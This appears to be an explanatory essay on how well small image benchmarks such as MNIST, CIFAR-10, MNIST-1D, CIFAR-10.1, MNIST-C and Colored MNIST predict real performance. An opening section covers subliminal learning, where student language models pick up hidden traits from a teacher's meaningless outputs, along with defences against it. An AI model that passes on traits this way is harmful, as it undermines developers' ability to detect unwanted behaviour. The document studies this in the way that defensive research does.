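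Language models show the same effect, but under narrower conditions. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed it in Qwen, but found a weaker effect in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In Qwen, a student gave Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers when its teacher had been prompted to favour him, compared with about 0.06% when its teacher was an ordinary model. However, students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

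The training method also matters. Most of these studies use LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's capacity depends on a number called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect in language models peaks at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw it only under low-rank training. They found that it depends on optimisers such as Adam, which adapt the step size for each weight, and does not occur with plain gradient steps.

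Kitkana and Arora's MNIST network had no such addition. All its weights were free to change, and in language models the effect vanishes under that condition. The MNIST experiment was therefore a sound demonstration that meaningless outputs can carry a trait, but a developer who used it to predict when this happens in a language model would have got an important condition wrong.

### A small dataset built to separate models

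Some of MNIST's weaknesses don't come from its size. Greydanus designed MNIST-1D to be much harder than MNIST, even though each example is a sequence of only 40 numbers, about 20 times smaller than an MNIST image. A program makes each example by taking a simple template for a digit, padding it, shifting it sideways by a random amount, stretching it, and adding noise and a slope. Researchers can change the settings for any of these steps, whereas MNIST's images are fixed.

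Greydanus trained the same kinds of classifier on both datasets, and on a version of MNIST-1D with the 40 positions shuffled in the same way for every example:

| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Recurrent network | over 99% | 91% | 57% |
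| Human expert | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

Shuffling the positions lowers the convolutional network's accuracy by 38 points, because it relies on neighbouring positions being related. The fully connected network treats all positions alike and loses no accuracy. On ordinary MNIST both score above 99%, so a researcher could easily miss this difference.

MNIST-1D may not stay useful for ranking new designs. Beebe and colleagues report that two newer types of convolutional network come close to the human score. The default test set has only 1,000 examples, so by the earlier saturation formula, a gap between 94% and 96% is barely larger than the noise.

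Greydanus also used the dataset in a two-day study of why some heavily pruned networks train as well as full ones. A network with 92% of its weights removed kept its advantage when every sequence was reversed, but lost much of it when the positions were shuffled. The surviving weights in its first layer also sat next to each other more often than expected by chance. Both findings suggest that pruning had selected connections between neighbouring positions.

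Another experiment shows that an advantage on a small dataset can disappear even on MNIST. Greydanus used a second network to learn a new non-linear function to apply between a classifier's layers. On MNIST-1D it beat the standard choices, by more than five percentage points according to Beebe and colleagues. In convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ranked in the middle. Greydanus suspected that learning the function on larger data would improve it.

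### Is failure more informative than success?

A common rule of thumb holds that a method that fails on MNIST will fail on anything harder, while one that succeeds has proved little. The rule is partly right. Let $W$ mean that a method works on the large system that matters, and $S$ that it succeeds on MNIST. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(W\mid S)}{P(\text{not }W\mid S)}=\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(S\mid W)}{P(S\mid\text{not }W)}.$$

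Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all proposed methods work on the large system, and that 95% of those that work and 80% of those that don't succeed on MNIST. Success on MNIST then raises the probability that a method works from 50% to only 54%, while failure lowers it to 20%. Failure is the stronger evidence here because methods that work rarely fail on MNIST. If 15% of them failed instead of 5%, a failure would lower the probability only to 43%, and discarding every method that failed would mean losing many good ones.

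Good methods sometimes fail on small data. One example is liminal training, a proposed defence against subliminal learning. It holds the student model close to its original behaviour early in training, when it picks up traits fastest, and then gradually loosens this constraint. Its inventors reported that it suppresses the transfer of traits in small language models. When Kitkana and Arora tried it on MNIST, the students' accuracy on digits fell only from 55.3% to 49.0%. The defence slowed the students' learning of digits at first, but they sped up again as the constraint loosened.

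Kitkana and Arora take this as a warning that defences which only weaken the bias between the gradients may be unreliable. That is a reasonable concern, but the later findings on LoRA suggest that the trait may be transmitted by a somewhat different mechanism in language models, one that the defence suits better. A team that screened defences on MNIST would have dropped this one before trying it on language models, where it worked.

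The defence that did work on MNIST, subtracting the digit gradient, stopped the transfer almost completely. But computing that gradient requires labelled examples of the trait, which on MNIST are ordinary digits with their labels. A developer who fears that a teacher has some unknown harmful trait has no such examples.

A method can also seem to fail on MNIST because there is little room to improve. In Greydanus's comparison, a fully connected network already scores above 99% on MNIST, so convolution appears to add almost nothing, but it adds 26 percentage points on MNIST-1D.

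If a method fails on MNIST, that therefore disproves the claim that it works on every network and every kind of data, since one counterexample is enough. The failure is much weaker evidence against the claim that the method works on one particular large system. How much weaker depends on whether the method failed for a reason that also applies to the large system. Finding that out requires an experiment on the cause, such as the one with the subtracted gradient.

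### Showing an effect and estimating a rate

One well-controlled case is enough to show that a failure can happen. The student models that learned digits from noise are such a case, because their accuracy fell to chance when Kitkana and Arora removed the suspected cause and changed little else. An average accuracy of 35% instead of 55% would have demonstrated the failure just as convincingly.

The 55% is the average accuracy of students in one artificial set-up, not an estimate of how often subliminal learning happens. Estimating a rate for real systems would require sampling the ways developers train and use them. The overall rate depends on how common each setting is, just as a classifier's accuracy in use depends on how common each class of image is.

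Nief and colleagues show how much the rate can vary between settings. They trained copies of Qwen on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, then asked about favourite animals. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. At rank 8, the students mentioned wolves in these shares of their answers, against a baseline of 8.9%:

| Prompt during training | Qwen prompt in use | No prompt in use | ChatGPT prompt in use |
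|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen prompt | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| No prompt | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT prompt | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts differ only in the names of the model and the company that made it. Wolves would appear in 23% of answers if all nine combinations were equally common, and in 46% if developers always kept the same prompt in training and in use. Neither figure is a real-world rate, because nobody has measured how common each combination is, and the table covers only one animal, one model and one rank.

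More experiments in the same few settings would not show how often a method fails in others. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and block hidden traits without knowing what they are, reports tests on a single Qwen model with rank-8 LoRA and notes that this follows the existing literature. The tests show that the defence can work in that setting. A developer who uses a different model, rank or prompt still has to measure how often it fails.

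## Do the scores hold on new images of the same kind?

An error rate measured on one set of images may not hold on new images of the same kind. Researchers collected new CIFAR-10 test images from the original source, following the original rules, and found that classifiers made about two to three times as many mistakes on them. On recovered MNIST digits, error rates rose by 8% to 43%. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed in either case.

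### A new test set for CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, built a second test set, now called CIFAR-10.1, while Tiny Images was still available. They imitated the original selection as closely as they could:

1. They looked up every CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images to find its search term. They kept the 25 most common terms for each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10.
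2. One researcher took the role of the 2009 students. For each term, this person looked at the images already in CIFAR-10, then picked new ones from the rest of Tiny Images under the original written rules. This gave about 9,000 candidates.
3. Another researcher took the role of Krizhevsky's team and removed images that were unclear or broke the rules.
4. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining images at random, giving each search term the same share as in CIFAR-10. They replaced any image that was nearly a copy of another new image or of one in CIFAR-10.

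Matching the search terms mattered because CIFAR-10 has an odd mix of subjects. For example, its most common search term for airplanes is "stealth bomber". The researchers did not run any classifier on the new images until the set was complete, so the classifiers' mistakes could not influence the selection.

They first tested 30 classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, raised the number to 34 and repeated the experiment on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifiers ranged from methods older than modern convolutional networks to the best networks of 2018. These six cover the range:

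| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | New error ÷ old error | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1 → 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 2.4 | 6 → 5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 | 23 → 24 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 2.0 | 30 → 30 |
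| Random features | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 1.9 | 34 → 34 |

All 34 classifiers were less accurate on the new images, by 2.9 to 15.4 percentage points. Thirteen kept their rank, and none moved by more than four places. The better classifiers lost fewer points, but their error rates tended to grow by a larger factor. The best classifier's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the weakest classifier's nearly doubled.

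A straight line describes most of these results well:

$$a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7\%$$

The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.63 to 1.76. The Wide ResNet scored 95.9% on the original images, so the line gives $1.69\times 95.9-72.7=89.4\%$ for the new ones. It scored 89.7%, with an interval from 88.3% to 91.0%. A network trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) also fell almost exactly on the line, so its training gave it no extra protection against this change of images.

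The line fits less well at the top. It gives 93.6% for the best classifier, which scored 95.5%. It would also cap every future classifier at 96.3% on the new images, since that is its value for a perfect score on the old ones. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues got a better fit from a straight line on another scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})=u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})+v$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its inverse stretches the scale near 100%, so a step from 98% to 99% becomes larger than one from 80% to 81%. Recht and colleagues showed that this pattern would arise if every image had a difficulty, every classifier had a skill level, and the chance of a correct answer depended on the difference between the two. A harder test set would then lower $v$ for all classifiers and leave their order unchanged. They offered this as an illustration and warned against taking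 it for the true explanation.

The curve does fit the CIFAR-10 results. Fitting it to only the Wide ResNet and the weakest classifier gives $u\approx1.035$ and $v\approx-0.535$. With these values, it gives 95.4% for the best classifier, compared with the measured 95.5%.

### Overfitting, different images or bad luck

Let $S$ be the original test set and $S'$ the new one, and let $P$ and $P'$ be the distributions they came from. Recht and colleagues split the change in a classifier's error into three parts, which in the notation used here are

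$$\hat R_{S'}-\hat R_{S}=\underbrace{(R_P-\hat R_S)}_{\text{test-set overfitting}}+\underbrace{(R_{P'}-R_P)}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(\hat R_{S'}-R_{P'})}_{\text{sampling error}} .$$

Test-set overfitting arises when developers try many networks and settings and keep those that do best on the same 10,000 images, so the scores of the ones they keep are partly luck. The distribution gap is any systematic difference between the old and new images that remained despite the matching. With 2,000 new images, sampling error can account for only about 1.2 points in either direction, far less than most of the drops.

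We can't tell overfitting from a distribution gap with a single classifier, because $R_P$ is unknown. Recht and colleagues compared classifiers of different ages, since later ones came after more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If the later gains were mainly luck from that tuning, they should be smaller on new images, but they were larger. Going from ResNet-110 to Shake-Shake with Cutout adds 3.6 points on the original images and 7.8 on the new ones. Cutout, a training method that blanks out part of each training image, added only 0.12 points to one Shake-Shake network's original score but about 1.5 points to its new score.

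The growth is somewhat less impressive than it looks, since harder images leave more room for improvement. On the stretched scale, which allows for this, the slope is close to 1 instead of 1.69. But even a slope of 1 means that the later gains did not shrink, so the argument against heavy overfitting still holds. It doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every classifier's score by about the same amount.

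Several other explanations failed when the team tested them. Retuning one network's training settings for the new images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to its training data raised its accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.4% at best. Redividing the original 60,000 images into training and test sets five times gave three networks nearly the same scores as before, so the official split was not unusually easy. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for classifiers in each set, without knowing which set an image came from. On average, they scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images.

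The team then trained networks to tell the new images from the old. The best was right 53.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So the difference between the two test sets was too subtle for these networks to detect, yet it lowered ordinary classifiers' accuracy by about eight points.

The likeliest source is the human selection. In the ImageNet experiment, online workers picked out the photographs that showed a given class, and the team recorded what share of the workers picked each one. It then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images from all three. Average accuracy, compared with the original ImageNet images, was

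- 11.8 points lower on photographs that 73% of workers had picked on average,
- 3.2 points lower where the average was 85%,
- 2.1 points higher where it was 93%.

A researcher slightly more willing than the 2009 students to accept a doubtful picture could have caused much of the CIFAR-10 drop in the same way, but the ImageNet result doesn't prove that this happened.

### The recovered MNIST digits

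To detect overfitting that affects all classifiers equally, Recht and colleagues needed test images that were certain to come from the original distribution. They suggested that the makers of future datasets keep an extra test set hidden for several years. MNIST happens to have something similar, because its creators never released 50,000 of its test digits.

Yadav and Bottou rebuilt these digits from the NIST originals. They also rebuilt the 10,000 familiar ones, to check that their image processing was accurate enough. A variant of LeNet-5 got 0.82% of the official test digits wrong and 0.81% of the rebuilt versions, so the processing made no real difference. On the 50,000 recovered digits, the same network got 1.08% wrong. Other classifiers showed the same pattern:

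| Classifier trained on MNIST | Error on the usual 10,000 | Error on the recovered 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (vote of the 3 most similar training digits) | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Plain network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 variant | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Combination of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

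The models rank almost the same on the new images. Only ResNet-18 and VGG-11 change places, and the differences between them are within the noise. LeNet's error rate rises by 0.26 percentage points, which means 32% more mistakes. The rise is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

Yadav and Bottou attribute the higher error rates to 25 years of repeated use of the same test digits, but that may be only part of the cause. The nearest-neighbour method has hardly anything to tune except the number of neighbours, yet its error rose by 0.24 points, about as much as LeNet's (although for this method the rise could be chance). The recovered digits may also be a little harder, which would mean that overuse did even less damage. The census half of the usual test set comes from just 48 workers, who may have written more neatly than the other 240 or so.

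### Why comparisons outlast error rates

When two classifiers take the same test, they share its luck. An unusually easy set of digits flatters both, and leaves the difference between them much as it was. Yadav and Bottou turn this into a calculation. Only the digits on which exactly one of the two classifiers is wrong help to separate them. Let $n_{12}$ be the number that classifier 1 gets wrong and classifier 2 gets right, and $n_{21}$ the number for which the reverse holds. Classifier 1 is worse, with 95% confidence, if

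$$n_{12}-n_{21}\;\ge\;1.7\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}} .$$

Suppose that classifier 1 makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 digits, classifier 2 makes 170, and they share 160 of these mistakes, so that $n_{12}=40$ and $n_{21}=10$. The difference is 30, which exceeds the 12 that the formula requires. Comparing the two error rates separately would leave the result unclear, because they are 2.0% and 1.7%, each give or take about 0.3 points, and the ranges overlap.

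Repeated use of a test set weakens both kinds of conclusion, because with enough attempts some classifier will do well by luck. A common safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false conclusion by the number of tests. With this correction, the comparison above would still hold if it were one of 4,545. But after only 50 experiments, the range for classifier 1's own error rate widens to 2.0% ± 0.5 percentage points, which includes classifier 2's rate.

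The correction strictly applies only if researchers fix all their comparisons in advance, which they can't do when each new network builds on the last one's results. Pairing also removes only the variation that comes from the choice of test images. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026), which uses paired tests to compare small networks on CIFAR-10, points out that these tests don't capture the variation between training runs. Pairing also assumes that future images come from the same distribution, so it can't explain why the ranking held on CIFAR-10.1, where the images were harder. Explaining that requires something like the difficulty model to be roughly true, with the new images harder for all the classifiers in much the same way.

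### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately caused overfitting so that they could measure it directly. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew new training, validation and test sets for every run. Developers are supposed to choose settings using the validation images, so that the test images stay untouched. They did 30 runs for each of eight network designs and trained 30 networks with random settings in each run, 7,200 in all. They then compared the network that did best on the validation images with the one that did best on the test images.

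Choosing networks by their test-set scores inflated those scores on CIFAR-10 and on the study's four other datasets, including MNIST-1D. The inflation was often small compared with other sources of variation, such as how the images happened to be divided. In many cases, choosing by scores on validation images led to the same network. The ranking of the designs stayed essentially the same when all of them were tuned the same way. However, it is unfair to compare a network tuned on the test set with one tuned on validation images, and this affects records such as An and colleagues' 99.91% on MNIST.

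Thirty settings per run is far less tuning than the field has done on CIFAR-10 since 2009, so the experiment can't show how much that tuning has inflated scores. Evidence from competitions is reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that scores on the public leaderboards of Kaggle, a competition website, predicted the order of entries on hidden data remarkably well, even though thousands of teams can compete on the same task.

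Researchers have several explanations for why overusing a test set does so little harm. Recht and colleagues suggest that developers try only a narrow range of networks, all trained in similar ways on the same images, so they have few chances to fit the test set by luck. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes an explanation from a 2019 study, that a task with many classes is harder to overfit than one with two. Recht and colleagues found little in their own results to favour any one explanation.

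### Newer and pretrained networks

The 2019 experiment did not cover the pretrained networks that now hold the CIFAR-10 records. The closest recent evidence on such networks is from ImageNet. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) takes networks pretrained without labels and compares their scores on the original ImageNet test images with their scores on the new ones that Recht and colleagues collected. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.99, with only minor changes in rank.

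The drop has also persisted. In *Fast and Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on real photographs from 100 ImageNet classes scores 77.1% on ordinary test images and 66.1% on the new ones. This 11-point drop is about the same as that of the 2019 classifiers.

It is hard to predict from the older results how a current CIFAR-10 record holder would score on CIFAR-10.1. For a network with 99.6% on the original images, the straight line gives 95.6% and the curve on the stretched scale gives 98.6%. The two agree closely over most of the range that Recht and colleagues tested, but here they imply error rates of 4.4% and 1.4%. Pretraining could also shift a network's score away from both predictions. Testing the network would settle the question only if it had never seen the CIFAR-10.1 images. A pretrained network may have seen them, because both CIFAR-10.1 and large pretraining collections use photographs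 from the web.

### Wrong labels

Some test labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used datasets for such errors. They used a program to flag examples for which a trained network confidently predicted a different label. For the image datasets, five online workers then looked at each flagged image, and the team counted the label as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it.

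MNIST and CIFAR-10 had the lowest shares of rejected labels among the ten datasets. On MNIST, the program flagged 100 test digits and the workers rejected 15 of the labels, or 0.15% of the test set. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 275 images and they rejected 54 labels, or 0.54%. The average over all ten datasets was at least 3.3%. A rejected label isn't always plainly wrong. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, the workers agreed on a different label for 18, agreed that neither suggested label fitted for 4, and reached no majority on the other 32.

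These counts are probably too low, because nobody checked the images that the program had not flagged. Experts examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet images and found label problems in 16% of them. The share on CIFAR-10 should be much smaller, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are easy to confuse.

A correction of about half a point at most matters little for a network that gets 5% of CIFAR-10 wrong, but it matters a great deal for the record holders. The CIFAR-10 record holder makes only about 39 mistakes, fewer than the 54 doubtful labels, so its answers must match at least 15 labels that most of the workers did not accept. The MNIST record holder, with nine mistakes, must match at least six of the 15 doubtful labels. Above this level, a network may score higher because it better predicts the labellers' mistakes.

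Rankings on the full test sets did not change when Northcutt and colleagues corrected or removed the bad labels, but they found a reversal on the mislabelled images alone. On 1,428 ImageNet pictures with a clear correction, the small network ResNet-18 gave the correct label for 82% and the much larger NASNet for 66%, although NASNet is far better on ImageNet as a whole. They conclude that smaller networks may be the better choice where labels are often wrong, and report the same effect on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 did better than the larger VGG-19. But the CIFAR-10 result rests on only 18 images, of which VGG-11 got 12 right and VGG-19 got 7, and a difference of five images is too small to base a choice on.

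### Near-copies of training images

A test image that is almost the same as a training image measures memory more than recognition. Barz and Denzler (*Do We Train on Test Data?*, 2019) used a network to find the most similar training image for each CIFAR-10 test image, and a person judged the closest pairs. They found near-copies of 286 test images in the training set and of another 39 elsewhere in the test set, for a total of 3.25% of the test images. ResNet-110's error rate was 0% on the images with a near-copy in the training set and 5.3% on the whole test set.

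Barz and Denzler replaced all of these images with new ones from Tiny Images and called the result ciFAIR. The error rates of six networks rose by 0.30 to 0.52 points, and by 0.41 on average. Only two networks changed places in the ranking, and they had been 0.01 points apart. The problem is more serious in the related CIFAR-100, where 10% of the test images have near-copies and error rates rose by 2.73 points on average.

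Recht and colleagues counted about 800 near-copies in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 8%. They inspected the ten closest images for each test image, by two measures of similarity, where Barz and Denzler looked only at the closest one and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. The larger count still explains little of the drop on CIFAR-10.1. If a network scores 93% overall and gets every near-copy right, its accuracy $a$ on the other images follows from

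$$0.93=0.92\,a+0.08\times 1,\qquad a\approx 0.924 .$$

That is a loss of 0.6 points, while networks of this kind lost about eight. Barz and Denzler evidently missed some near-copies, since *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, announces an updated version of ciFAIR that replaces more of them.

### Why a safety claim needs the error rate itself

In most cases, researchers can still use the old test sets to tell which of two training methods is better. New images, years of tuning, wrong labels and near-duplicate images have all changed the scores, but they haven't changed the ranking of the classifiers much. Even if every published accuracy were several points too high, the field would mostly have kept the right methods.

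A safety claim is usually about whether a system is good enough, and even the best of the 34 classifiers may fail too often. Suppose a buyer accepts an image classifier only if it gets at most 4% of pictures wrong. Fifteen of the 34 classifiers meet this limit on the original CIFAR-10 test set, but none does on CIFAR-10.1. If the Wide ResNet handled 1,000 pictures a day, it would make about 41 mistakes at its original error rate and 103 at its new one, and catching them would take more than twice the staff.

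Freiesleben and Zezulka point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) that reusing a test set to choose models does not always invalidate the estimated error rate, but can make its margin of error much wider. That margin may be too wide for a buyer with a 4% limit.

There is no standard discount to apply to a published score. The fitted lines for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have slopes of 1.69 and 1.11, and their offsets also differ. LeNet's error on MNIST grew by a third, while the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-10 grew by a factor of 2.5. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one set of new images but rose by 2.1 points on a set chosen more strictly from the same pool. In each case, the researchers learned how much the score changed only by collecting new images and counting the mistakes.

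## How do scores change when conditions change?

The rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and MNIST imitated the originals as closely as possible, but systems in use face much larger changes. Ordinary image faults such as blur, fog and off-centre digits multiply one MNIST network's error rate by twelve. Classifiers that do well on the original images still tend to do well under many changed conditions. There are exceptions, especially when classifiers rely on a clue that no longer predicts the right label, and these can't be foreseen from an ordinary test score.

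### What the two test sets leave out

| Missing from the test images | How it can cause a failure in use |
|---|---|
| High resolution | If a program shrinks a camera frame from 1,920 pixels across to CIFAR-10's 32, a road sign 60 pixels wide becomes a single pixel. |
| Clutter (in MNIST) | A 1 that touches a printed line on a form can look like a 7. |
| Several objects at once | A classifier that gives one label per picture can report the truck and miss the dog in front of it. |
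| Unequal class frequencies | If one part in 1,000 is faulty, a classifier that is right on 99% of both good and faulty parts raises ten false alarms for each fault it finds. |
| Inputs outside the ten classes | A digit classifier that receives a letter B has to call it a digit, perhaps an 8. |
| Sequences in time | The label of an approaching object can change from one video frame to the next, so a vehicle brakes and releases repeatedly. |
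| Sensor faults | A faulty column of pixels puts the same stripe through every image, so many errors come at once. |
| Changes over the years | A classifier trained on CIFAR-10's cars, all photographed before 2010, meets body shapes that did not exist then. |

Researchers have studied some changes in conditions much more than others. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 papers on choosing test inputs for neural networks. Eleven covered adversarial examples and eight covered corrupted inputs, but only two covered naturally occurring shifts, and none covered changed class frequencies.

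*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested ImageNet classifiers on short sequences in which a photograph gradually changes size. A ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times a second at 30 frames per second. Many of ImageNet's classes are similar, so some of these changes would be harmless in practice.

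### Corrupted photographs and digits

The same paper introduced the standard way to test for image faults. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of corruption:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of a test set. These versions are called ImageNet-C for ImageNet and CIFAR-10-C for CIFAR-10. Developers are supposed to use the corruptions only for testing.

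To compare corruptions of different difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

On clean ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% and AlexNet has one of 43.5%, so ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer mistakes. On corrupted photographs, ResNet-50's error averages 76.7% of AlexNet's, so it makes only about 23% fewer. Its error rate also rises slightly more than AlexNet's between clean and corrupted images. Progress on the ordinary test set therefore helped with corrupted images, but by much less than the clean scores suggest.

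Some changes to training and design helped. Adding photographs repainted in the style of other pictures to the training data, which makes texture a less useful clue, cut ResNet-50's average corruption error to 69.3%. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, reached 62.2% without special training.

Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, ran a similar test on digits. They began with 31 corruptions and kept 15, each at a single severity that raised the networks' error rates but left the digits readable to people. The second column below shows the error rates of a small convolutional network that had 0.8% error on clean digits. The other columns show the same network's error rates after extra training, either on the other 30 corruptions or on the tested corruption itself.

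| Corruption | Trained on clean digits | Trained on the 30 others | Trained on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to one side | 43.7% | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Outlines only | 32.8% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Inverted stripe | 8.5% | 24.6% | 0.7% |
| Fog | 8.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Zigzag line | 8.2% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Motion blur | 6.3% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Rotation | 6.3% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Glass blur | 6.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
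| Impulse noise | 4.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Change of size | 4.0% | 14.6% | 0.6% |
| Brightness | 2.7% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Slant | 2.3% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Splashes | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Dotted line | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Shot noise | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| **Average** | **9.3%** | **7.8%** | **0.9%** |

Two corruptions cause more than half of the errors in the second column. The worst is a simple shift to one side. MNIST's creators centred every digit, so the network had no off-centre examples to learn from.

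The last column shows that the network can learn to handle any of these faults if the developers know which one to expect. Training on the 30 other faults helps much less. It reduces the error on shifted digits, perhaps because some of those faults also move parts of the digit, but it triples the error on stripes. Developers who train a system on a long list of faults can't assume that it will handle one that isn't on the list.

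The 9.3% figure does not estimate the error rate in any real setting. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs, but the benchmarks weight all corruptions equally because nobody knows the real frequencies. This network would have an error rate of 1.7% on images from a scanner that produced only shot noise, and 43.7% on images from one that always shifted the digit. Mu and Gilmer also chose the severities to make the test useful, and milder or harsher ones would have changed every number.

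Benchmarks could overestimate or underestimate robustness. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that benchmarks such as ImageNet-C underestimate it in many applications. This may be right, since a camera in use often has the same fault for hours and a system could adjust to it, whereas ImageNet-C tests each image separately.

### A classifier that learns the colour

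Corruptions make the useful parts of an image harder to see. A different problem arises when a classifier has learned to use something that only happened to go with the right answer in the training data. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, and a classifier that relies on it has learned a shortcut. *Colored MNIST*, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is the best-known small example. The researchers built it in three steps:

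1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, so there are only two classes.
2. They switched each label with a probability of 25%. Even a perfect reader of digits therefore gets only 75% right.
3. They coloured every image red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in a second training set and 10% in the test set.

| Classifier | Accuracy with the training colours | Accuracy with the test colours |
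|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape alone (theoretical) | 75% | 75% |

A classifier that used only colour would get 85% right on average over the two training sets and 10% on the test set. The ordinary network's scores are close to these. (Its extra two points in training presumably come from memorising some of the images.) Relying on colour was in one sense correct, because colour is right for 85% of the training images and shape for only 75%. The network would therefore also score higher than a classifier that used shape on new images with the training colours. A developer who chose between the classifiers on such a test set would pick the one that fails when the colours change.

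Invariant risk minimization uses the difference between the two training sets. Let $f$ be the network's numerical output, whose sign gives the class and whose size gives the confidence, and let $L_e(f)$ be its loss on training set $e$. The method minimises

$$\sum_e\left[L_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The number $w$ raises or lowers the network's confidence. If the confidence already suits a training set, a small change in $w$ brings no improvement, and the second term, the penalty, is zero. A network that relies on colour should be 80% confident on one set and 90% on the other, so no single level suits both and it incurs a penalty. A network that relies on shape should be 75% confident on both, so it incurs none. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. If the colour had matched the label equally often in both training sets, a network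 that relies on colour would also have avoided the penalty.

Real datasets contain similar shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network trained to find collapsed lungs in X-ray images. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, and the network learned to detect the tube. Such a network could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

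Colored MNIST has been less useful for finding a remedy. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven image collections to compare methods meant to cope with new sources of data, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as any of them. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one shortcut benchmark often do poorly on another. It advises developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most like their own problem.

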